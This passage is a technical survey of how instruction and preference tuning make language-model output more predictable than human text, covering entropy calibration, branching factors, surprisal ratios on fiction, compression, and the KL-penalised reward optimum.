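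The ranking of genres can depend on what the scorer has read. Giulianelli and Fernández report GPT-2's perplexity on three kinds of human language, both for the released model and after further training on text of the same kind:

| | GPT-2 as released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Written chat in a picture game | 43.4 | 14.9 |
| Spoken British conversation | 66.5 | 8.7 |

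The order of the three genres reverses completely depending on which model scores them. Conversation is the least predictable for a model trained mostly on web pages and the most predictable for a model that has learned the patterns of such conversations. When a genre is unfamiliar to the scoring model, part of its apparently high information rate comes from that unfamiliarity.

A fair human baseline is therefore a range for one genre, measured with a stated scoring model and amount of context. Surprisal is usually high in the opening words and at the start of each new unit, and low at the ends of units. Averaged over longer stretches, it stays roughly level in some news writing and gradually falls in dialogue. Because human surprisal varies in these ways, a model's text could depart from human writing by being too even or too uneven.

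## Does text from tuned models carry less information per token than human text?

Text from tuned models usually carries less information per token than human text, but the size of the difference depends on which model does the scoring. When tuned models score both, human text is two to four times as surprising as their own. When a separate model scores both, the difference is roughly half a bit per token at most. Results for base models conflict, with their output above the human level in one set of measurements and well below it in another.

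### Where base models start

Braverman and colleagues introduced entropy calibration in 2020. A model's calibration error is the gap between its entropy over its own output and its log loss on human text:

$$\text{calibration error} = H(p) - L(p)$$

A positive error means the model's own text is less predictable to it than human text, and a negative error means it is more predictable. Both numbers come from the same model, so the test does not depend on an outside scorer.

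Entropy that is too high or too low produces visible faults in the text. Cao and colleagues print samples in which Qwen2.5-14B, an open base model from Alibaba, continues Wikipedia articles. Samples with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token are fluent prose. Those between 4.9 and 7.6 nats are incoherent, and those below 1 nat include a list of invented storm names and an apparent copy of a real article about a television episode.

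Cao and colleagues measured calibration in 19 base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 forum stories and 5,000 programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose further above log loss as the models wrote, while log loss on the human originals stayed level or fell slightly.

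The usual explanation is that errors accumulate, because a base model never had its own output as input in training. One odd choice puts it in a context unlike anything in its training data, where its predictions are worse, and further odd choices follow. Cao and colleagues reduce this to a simple model in which a text derails for good once it contains a token that the model saw only once in training. If $q$ is the chance of derailing at each token and $C$ is the extra entropy of derailed text, the average entropy at step $t$ is approximately

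$$H_t \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

If one token in 10,000 derails the text and derailed text has 5 nats more entropy, average entropy will have risen by about half a nat after 1,000 tokens.

More training data lowers $q$, but very slowly for ordinary prose. Word frequencies have a long tail, so a larger collection always adds new words that occur only once. If the frequency of the word at rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^\alpha$, then $q$ shrinks with the number of training tokens $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. For program code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3. The measured calibration errors fell with model size at similar rates, with exponents of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. At those rates, a model a hundred times larger would have four-fifths of the error on prose and a quarter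 of the error on code. Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish the link with word frequencies.

### Tuning lowers entropy, sometimes too far

Base models that become less coherent as they write would make poor assistants, but tuned models can write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues therefore ran the instruction-tuned versions of three of the families on the same tasks (Pythia has none). Instruction tuning generally lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. In the largest models, entropy went from above the log loss on human text to below it.

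"Human level" here means the tuned model's own log loss, which tuning also changed. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 3.0 nats and a log loss of 2.5, and tuning changes these to 2.7 and 2.9. The calibration error (entropy minus log loss) goes from +0.5 to −0.2, but the tuned model's entropy is still higher than the base model's estimate for human text. A negative calibration error shows that human text has a higher average surprisal under the model than the model's own text does. That alone doesn't show that the model's text has less information than human text by any common standard.

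Llama 3 was an exception, since tuning seemed to increase its calibration error instead of reducing it. Cao and colleagues suspect they misconfigured the tokenizer, but a later result on fiction, described below, suggests that the exception may be real.

### How many next words are left?

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the same change as a number of options. Their branching factor is the exponential of the entropy rate:

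$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $Y_{1:N}$ is an output of $N$ tokens. The possible outputs form a tree, and the branching factor $B$ is the number of branches at each step in a regular tree with the same total entropy. If outputs are 100 tokens long and their total entropy is 110 nats, the branching factor is $e^{1.1}$, or about 3.

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, drawing 50 outputs for each prompt. The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories and meaningless strings of characters. The tuned models' branching factors, or effective number of options for the next token, were typically two to five times smaller, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of some outputs, the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2. This reduces entropy from 3.6 bits to about a quarter of a bit,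 which makes the opening word nearly certain. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

Tuning changed little on tasks that already left the model little choice. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its tuned version 1.28. Yang and colleagues used a lower temperature for that test, which reduces both figures and probably hides some of the difference.

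Two features of the method make the main figures hard to compare with other studies. At each step, Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90 percent of the probability, and computed entropy over those. This removes the long tail from a base model's predictions, but it also sets a tuned model's entropy to exactly zero wherever one token has more than 90 percent, so it is unclear whether the cut-off makes the ratio between the two models' entropies too large or too small. They also put the tuned models' prompts in chat format, so the comparison changes both the model and the format. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a tuned model's entropy can be far lower in a chat reply than on an ordinary web page.

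The branching factor also involves no human text. It shows that tuning reduces the number of options, but not whether people have more or fewer options than a tuned model.

### Professional fiction, one sentence at a time

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compares each of 28 models directly with human authors. The comparison uses short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2010 and 2019 and *Tell-Me-A-Story*, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. Going through each story sentence by sentence, Sui gave the model all the preceding text and had it write as many tokens as the author's next sentence contained. The model then scored both continuations. Sui sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off and gave the models no chat format or instruction.

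For every model, human sentences had higher surprisal than the model's own. The ratio of human to model surprisal was between 2.07 and 2.33 for the base models and higher for most tuned models, up to 3.90. The table gives medians for the *New Yorker* stories. Its last column is the sum of the model's surprisal on its own text and the gap Sui reports, and is approximate because medians don't add exactly.

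| | Human-to-model ratio, base → tuned | Surprisal of the model's own text (nats) | Surprisal of human text (nats, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.20 → 3.30 | 1.16 → 0.91 | 2.5 → 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 → 3.90 | 1.14 → 0.76 | 2.5 → 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 → 2.13 | 1.10 → 1.21 | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 → 2.07 | 1.06 → 1.10 | 2.2 → 2.3 |

Two changes raise the ratio. In Olmo 3 7B, tuning lowered the surprisal of the model's own text by a quarter of a nat and raised the surprisal of the human text by about half a nat, so more than half of the increase in the gap comes from human writing becoming harder for the model to predict. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the two changes are about equal. When the ratio goes from 2.2 to 3.9, the model's own writing has lost a third of its information by the model's own measure, rather than the nearly half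 implied by the ratio alone.

Sui also tested "thinking" versions, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. In all three families with a thinking version, that version had a higher ratio than the base model. Olmo 3 7B's thinking version had a ratio of 2.74, between the base model's 2.20 and the instruction-tuned version's 3.30. Qwen3 4B's thinking version was no closer to the human level than its instruction-tuned version (3.32 against 3.28).

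Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B are the exceptions. Tuning barely changed their ratios, and the surprisal of their own text rose slightly, whereas it fell in the other nine model pairs. Because Llama is an exception here too, a tokenizer fault is a less likely explanation for Cao and colleagues' result. Yet Yang and colleagues found that tuned Llama 3 models had far fewer options than their base versions. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues measured the tuned models in chat format, whereas Sui had them continue plain text, though no study has tested this directly. Llama's tuning may have narrowed its predictions mainly when it acts as an assistant.

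Tuning also lowered the other families' perplexity on their own continuations in plain text, from 3.21 to 2.48 for Olmo 3 7B and from 3.14 to 2.14 for Gemma 3 4B, the largest drop in the study. These drops are by factors of about 1.3 and 1.5, while Yang and colleagues report factors of two to five. The models and tasks differ too, but the chat format probably accounts for much of their larger drops.

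Model size made little difference to the base models' ratios, which changed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest members of a family, but it did affect how much tuning raised the ratio. In the Olmo 2 family, tuning raised it by 38 percent at 7 billion parameters and by only 8 percent at 32 billion. The increase was also smaller in the largest Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest, though Gemma's tuned models showed no steady trend with size. In Qwen2.5, Cao and colleagues found that tuning changed the larger models more, but they note that this did not hold in every family. The evidence does not support a general rule about size, and none of these models is near the size or ability of the leading commercial ones.

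### Is fiction a special case?

Sui repeated the test with eight tuned models. The median ratio was 3.07 for student essays, 3.31 for Reuters news and 3.11 for amateur stories from Reddit. By this measure, the gap is about the same in stories as in essays, and slightly larger in news.

Sui puts more weight on a different measure, pointwise mutual information, which is how much the preceding text raises the probability of each token in a continuation:

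$$\text{PMI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(t_i \mid \text{story so far}, t_{<i}) - \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

The second term is the token's log probability when the model sees only the continuation. The models' continuations depended on the earlier text more than the human ones did, by 1.71 nats per token in essays, 1.73 in news and 2.15 in stories. The difference was largest in stories, where human writers depart from the earlier text more than the models do. It was smaller in essays and news, where facts and conventions constrain any writer more.

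The subtraction can cancel only part of a model's advantage in scoring its own text, although Sui argues that it cancels all of it. The model drew its continuation from the first of the two distributions, not the second, so its tokens, unlike human tokens, tend to have high probabilities in the first term without a matching increase in the second.

### Why do the base-model results disagree?

Cao and colleagues' base models generated text whose entropy was higher than the models' log loss on human text, but Sui's base models generated text less than half as surprising as human text. Both studies sampled at temperature 1 without a cut-off and had each model score its own text, so their results should agree more closely. Neither paper reconciles them, so the explanation below is inferred from their methods.

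The clearest difference is the length of the continuations. Sui's are single sentences, averaging about 22 tokens in the *New Yorker* stories, while Cao and colleagues let the models write up to 1,024. If entropy starts near the log loss and climbs as errors accumulate, a single sentence ends before entropy has risen much. This explains why Sui's base models are not above the human level, but not why they are so far below it, since an accurate model should have a ratio close to 1 over the first sentence.

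The choice of text probably matters little. Sui's Reddit stories, which come from the same forum as those of Cao and colleagues, gave about the same ratios as professional fiction, even though published literary fiction may well be harder to predict than amateur stories. However, that test included only tuned models.

Sui's software gave exact probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. For any other token, Sui took the log probability of the twentieth and subtracted 2 nats. Suppose the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, or 6.9 nats of surprisal. Every token outside the top 20 then counts as 8.9 nats, including one with a probability of one in a million, which should count as 13.8. Human sentences contain more tokens from outside the top 20 than the models' sentences. As Sui points out, exact values would probably widen the gap between human and model text,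 which would increase the disagreement with Cao and colleagues.

Sui reports medians, while Cao and colleagues report means. A few incoherent continuations from a base model would raise the mean but barely change the median. To raise the average from 1.1 nats to the human 2.5, however, nearly a quarter of the sentences would have to average 7 nats, which is almost as incoherent as the worst sample that Cao and colleagues print. That is hard to believe for single sentences that each follow a whole human-written story.

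Cao and colleagues generated text with the full model but scored it with a compressed copy that stores each parameter in 4 bits. The copy's predictions differ slightly from the original's, which should make the generated text look a little more surprising than it was to the full model. The same copy also scored the human text, so the effect on the calibration error is probably small.

These differences explain only part of the disagreement. The figures for human text look sound, since Sui's base models give the *New Yorker* stories between about 2.2 and 2.6 nats and Zhong and colleagues found 2.56 for Reddit stories. The 1.1 nats for base models' own text looks oddly low. In a story-writing test by Yang and colleagues, one base model had a branching factor of 4.05, or 1.4 nats, even with the tail of its predictions cut off. Computing a base model's entropy at every position of the human sentences,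 and taking means, would show whether the model is overconfident from the first word.

In both studies, tuning usually lowers the entropy or surprisal of a model's own output. If base models start above the human level, tuning first brings them closer to human text and may then take them below it. If they start below the human level, tuning moves most of them further from it.

### What a separate scorer finds

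Text is less surprising to the model that wrote it than to other models. To measure this effect, Sui had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rescore the human sentences and the continuations by four other tuned models. The human sentences were still more surprising than those of any of the four models, but the ratios fell from between 3.2 and 3.9, when each model scored itself, to between 1.02 and 1.16. For example, Olmo 3 7B's ratio on the *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.30 to 1.02. Most of the gap in the original figures therefore arose because each model scored its own text.

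The difference in mutual information was more robust, but it also shrank substantially. For these four models on the *New Yorker* stories, it fell from 1.56–2.20 nats to 0.42–0.62 nats.

Other studies with fixed scorers found differences of about the same size. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) used GPT-2 to score 200 samples from M4, a collection of human and machine text from several websites. Most of the machine text in the part of M4 they used comes from Bloomz, an early instruction-tuned model. The table compares their result with Sui's and with that of the rewriting study from the opening section.

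| Texts | Scorer | Perplexity of human text | Perplexity of model text | Difference (bits per token, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* sentences, four tuned models (Sui) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22.5 | 15.4 to 21.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| *Tell-Me-A-Story* sentences, same models (Sui) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16.1 | 10.9 to 15.0 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Personal narratives and three assistants' rewrites (*Voice Under Revision*) | GPT-2 | 22.8 | 17.7 to 21.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
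| M4 samples (Creanga and Dinu) | GPT-2 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 0.4 |

By comparison, the self-scored gaps for Sui's four models were between 2.6 and 3.1 bits per token on the *New Yorker* stories. The agreement among the fixed-scorer results is encouraging because the texts, models and tasks have little in common. Two more studies found a difference in the same direction. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) used GPT-2 to score essays by people and by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and found that GPT-4 Turbo's essays had lower surprisal. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human texts with rewrites by language models and found that the rewrites generally had lower surprisal. The more a rewrite shortened the text, the smaller this difference was, which makes sense if shorter rewrites keep most of the content and so convey more per word.

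Sui's main results imply that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct assigns the human *New Yorker* sentences about 2.5 nats per token, but in Sui's check the same model assigns them 3.1. The two figures should be nearly equal, but they differ by more than any of the human-to-model differences that the check found. The direction of the check's result is fairly safe because human and model sentences went through the same procedure within it, but the exact size is less certain.

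The check also included no base models, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Text from the four tuned models was slightly more predictable than human text to an outside scorer, but the same models might have written equally predictable text before tuning, so the result cannot show that tuning caused the difference. Almost all the evidence that tuning lowers information per token comes from models scoring their own text.

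### Compression

Researchers can avoid using a language model by measuring how much a file compressor shrinks a text. Gzip replaces repeated strings of characters with short pointers to earlier copies, then gives common symbols shorter codes, so repetitive text shrinks more. The usual measure is the compressed size divided by the original size, and a lower ratio means a more regular text.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, applied gzip to a public collection in which people and six models continued the same human-written passages. Longer texts usually compress better, so they compared only texts of 466 to 489 words. The models' texts compressed better on average. They found the same difference between 9,279 Wikipedia articles and their versions on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which a language model rewrites Wikipedia's articles. But among short social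 media posts, those from Moltbook, a site whose users are AI agents, compressed about as well as human posts on Reddit, or slightly less well.

In Hadad and colleagues' first collection, which contains base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes, the tuned versions were closer to human text on the compression and repetition measures. One possible reason is that base models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrases, which gzip compresses extremely well, and that tuning prevents this. The models' output included a group of unusually compressible texts, as this explanation would predict, but Hadad and colleagues do not test the explanation.

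Creanga and Dinu found the opposite difference. In their samples from M4, machine text was less compressible than human text, with a gzip ratio of 0.587 against 0.541, even though the machine text was more predictable to GPT-2. Length may explain part of the difference in compression. The human samples contained more verbs on average (62 against 50), so they were probably longer. Unlike Hadad and colleagues, Creanga and Dinu do not report matching the samples for length. The age of Bloomz is another reason to give the result less weight.

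Still, the two measurements on the M4 samples are compatible, because gzip has no built-in model of English. It saves space only when a text repeats strings, whereas GPT-2 learned from millions of web pages which words are likely to follow others, such as "of" after "because". Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models drew on a wider vocabulary than the human writers but chose likely continuations at each step. Such text has few repetitions for gzip to exploit, even though a language model can predict most of its words.

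## Why does tuning make a model's output more predictable?

In preference training, developers usually want the model to earn a high reward while keeping what it learned earlier, so they subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the starting model's. This trade-off has an exact solution, which shows how a mild preference among raters can make a model's output much more predictable.

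### Reward training with a penalty

Let $p_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of writing a whole answer $y$ to some prompt, $q(y)$ the tuned model's probability of writing it, and $r(y)$ its reward. Training looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ is zero:

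$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, $\log q(y)$ equals $\log p_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. No other distribution does as well. As *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $q$ from $q^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO also builds on it.

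Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7. If the reward is higher by $5\beta$, training multiplies those odds by about 150.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that is typical of its kind, even when a less typical answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the base model's log probability, and write the reward as

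$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution gives

$$q^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so training raises their base-model probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Any positive $\alpha$ then shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely. This bias should matter most for jokes, stories and advice, where many answers are about equally useful.

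To look for the bias in real ratings, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the answer with the higher base-model probability more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, another large base model. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its log-probability difference from the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

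In a second test, five base models scored pairs of answers from four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This test is weaker evidence about human preferences than the first, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

The bias looks real, but these figures don't show how much it sharpens an actual model. Two equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the clearer or more grammatical one could be both more probable and more helpful. The units also don't match, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is then about 1.06, not the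 6.7 that comes from putting 0.57 straight into the formula.

### Why entropy falls while log loss rises

Suppose people continue a text in one of three equally good ways, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a base model has learned these exactly. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

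| | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Log loss on human text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| $\alpha = \beta$ | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| $\alpha = 2\beta$ | 4/5, 1/10, 1/10 | 0.92 | 1.82 |

With $\alpha = \beta$, the common continuation has a surprisal of 0.58 bits and each of the others 2.58. Entropy averages these surprisals by how often the model picks each continuation, while log loss averages them by how often people do. The model now picks the common continuation two times in three, so most of its choices have the low surprisal. People still pick it only half the time, and their other choices have a higher surprisal than before. The same change therefore makes the model's own text more predictable to it and human text less so, which is the pattern Cao and colleagues found after instruction tuning.

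Log loss can rise without entropy falling. Log loss rises here because the base model matched people exactly, so any change makes the match worse. Entropy falls only because the change favours what was already common. If the reward instead doubled the odds of the second continuation, the probabilities would become 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and entropy would rise slightly, to 1.52 bits.

A large enough reward gap can also concentrate the output, whatever the starting probabilities. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that an answer with a starting probability of 10 percent ends with at least 99 percent if its reward exceeds every other answer's by about $6.8\beta$. With the KL penalty, the optimum leaves some probability on every answer that was possible at the start. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents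 collapse, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

Preference training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. The penalty is then measured against the instruction-tuned model and typicality against the base model, so the optimum is a product of the two models' probabilities instead of a power of a single model's probabilities.

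The derivation also assumes that the tuned model can represent any distribution, which real models can't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this assumption when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. The ideal optimum keeps the valid answers in their original proportions. But if a model cannot reach that optimum, a weak penalty favours whichever achievable distribution produces valid answers most often, even one with very little variety.

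For example, suppose a base model solves a problem half the time, using ten equally likely solutions. One tuned model still uses all ten and is right 90 percent of the time. Another always attempts the same solution and is right 99 percent of the time. The second is about 2.5 nats further from the base model, but it still scores better overall when $\beta$ is below about 0.035.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, as the Allen Institute did when it trained Olmo 3 with verifiable rewards, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Without the penalty, the objective no longer holds correct answers to their original proportions, so their final proportions depend on the path that training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising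 average reward itself. A KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it. A model tries its likely answers more often, so they get more chances to earn a reward. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that rewarding an already likely token tends to lower entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one tends to raise it. In most cases, entropy declines rapidly.

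### Anchor spans

If tuning concentrates probability on certain whole answers, independent answers to one prompt should share long passages. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of Llama 2 and the first OLMo models, found that they do. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, such as a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript. They excluded the least likely tokens, and excluded more of them for the base models, so that the base and tuned models used about the same variety of short word sequences overall.

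Even so, the tuned models repeated long strings more often. On average, the most common 10-token string for a prompt appeared in 60 percent of a tuned model's answers, nearly twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the tuned answers shared a string of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

Counting exact strings misses small variations and doesn't capture order, so Li and colleagues aligned the 100 answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use to match related genetic sequences. Tuned answers overlapped more than base answers at every position, especially near the beginning and end. Li and colleagues call a passage an "anchor span" if it has at least 30 characters and occurs at the same place in the alignment in at least a fifth of the answers. Several anchor spans appeared word for word in the same order in the tuned models' answers, with varied text in between, while the base models'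 answers had no comparable structure.

Li and colleagues interpret the spans as an implicit blueprint. A model that writes one token at a time can't revise, so a long answer is safer if it passes through points from which the model can reliably continue. As evidence, they trained linear predictors on the internal states of Llama 2 7B to guess its tokens up to three steps ahead. The guesses were more accurate for the tuned version than for the base version. But they acknowledge that the tuned model's text is easier to predict in general, so the test does not establish that the model plans. Some of the difference in overlap may arise because a base model can follow a question with something other than an answer, such as more questions.

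An experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey gives somewhat better evidence of commitment. They gave a model a prompt that either asked for a particular topic or left the choice open, then started its reply with an opening on that topic. In every subject area they tried, the tuned model had higher entropy over the rest of the reply when the prompt had left the choice open. The base model showed the reverse. Their explanation is that the tuned model had settled on a topic before its first word, and the supplied opening conflicted with that topic.

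### Nudging a base model

Tuning might create new predictable passages, or it might steer the model towards passages that the base model could already produce. Yang and colleagues tested the second idea by "nudging" a base model, Llama 3 70B, as it wrote answers. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a smaller tuned model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied one word and the base model carried on. Most of these interventions came near the start of the answer, and the branching factor, or effective number of next tokens, fell quickly. Because the tuned model was much smaller, greater skill is unlikely to explain the drop.

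Yang and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly teaches a model to begin with stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", that lead to low-entropy paths the base model already had. Part of the fall in uncertainty comes from the experiment's design, because the tuned model took over where the base model was least certain. The finding that the tuned model seldom took over later in the output supports their conclusion more strongly.

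Not every opening has this effect. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. This happened in base and tuned models alike, so a model's own text tends to narrow its later choices even without tuning. Tuning lowers the overall level and makes the early decline steeper. (Cao and colleagues found the opposite trend in base models, probably because they did not cut off the tail of the distribution as Yang and colleagues did.)

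The sharpening formula also gives a reason for a tuned model to prefer such openings, because sharpening whole answers favours openings that leave little choice afterwards. Suppose a base model begins half its answers with "Sure", always followed by the same text, and half with "Well", followed by one of four equally likely texts. The "Sure" answer has a probability of 1/2, and each "Well" answer has a probability of 1/8. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of "Sure" to 80 percent. Lowering the temperature of each token separately would leave the two openings at 50 percent each.

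### Which training stage matters most?

A preference for typical text can affect a model only in training stages that use preferences, but predictability often rises earlier, during instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on a story-writing task after each training stage of two OLMo 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning reduced it by 42 percent and DPO by 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 26 percent, compared with 15 percent for instruction tuning. In a separate public set of models, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to about 2.17. These drops equal 0.79 and 0.11 bits. Part of the first drop probably comes from the tuned models' chat format.

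Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, which is related to entropy per token but not the same. They tested the thinking version (Think), the ordinary assistant (Instruct), and RL-Zero versions, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

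| | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods and ended with nearly the same amount of variety, but they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. By the time Think reached DPO, it had little variety left to lose. The comparison is imperfect because the developers began Instruct's training from the instruction-tuned Think model, so Instruct's 38 percent loss is what remained after a partial recovery.

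Instruction tuning uses no reward, so its effect needs a different explanation. If the example answers have low entropy, a model that matches them well will too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with its finding that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of the training data. The examples now often come from models that have been through preference training, so the rater's bias may reach a new model during instruction tuning, before developers collect any preferences for it. No study here separates the effect of this inherited bias from that of the examples' narrowness.

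Other work attributes more of the increase in predictability to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Given the Olmo results, both findings can be right for the models tested.

The RL-Zero models lost little variety, which suggests that verifiable rewards alone do not narrow output much. However, these models were also far less accurate, solving 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think. The loss of variety also depended on the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent.

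Tuning makes output less varied partly by removing wrong answers, which can differ from one another in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss of variety remained on one programming test, about 60 percent on mathematics and 83 percent on instructions with checkable formats.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that RLHF does not add to the distinctive style of AI text, which seems to conflict with all of the above. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in essays by 13 models, and compared their frequencies with those in large text collections. The base and tuned models did not differ significantly in any of the four pairs tested. Mahapatra suggests that the style comes mostly from the setting, since a request for an essay calls for formal,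 structured text whichever model receives it.

This explanation is plausible for part of the gap between models and the average human document, but the test is too weak to rule out an effect of tuning. The average ratio of model to human feature frequency more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo 1B it rose from 8 to 105. Headers alone account for over four-fifths of the 105, and with data this uneven, even a large difference can fail to reach significance. Only the two Llama pairs involved RLHF, and their averages moved in opposite directions. Feature counts also don't measure predictability, because a model can use a normal number of semicolons and still have few likely next words at each step.

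A larger study of vocabulary does find an effect. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) gave base and tuned models from six families the first halves of 42,000 medical abstracts and compared their continuations with the real second halves. It measured the share of 50-word windows that contained each word. Base and tuned models both overused "suggest" by a little over 9 percentage points. Tuned models overused "furthermore" by 7.7 points, nearly all of which appeared only after tuning. Many of the overused words were already common in scientific writing, as sharpening would predict. However, the models always chose their most likely next token, which exaggerates common wording even in a base model. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

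## Does tuning change how evenly information is spread?

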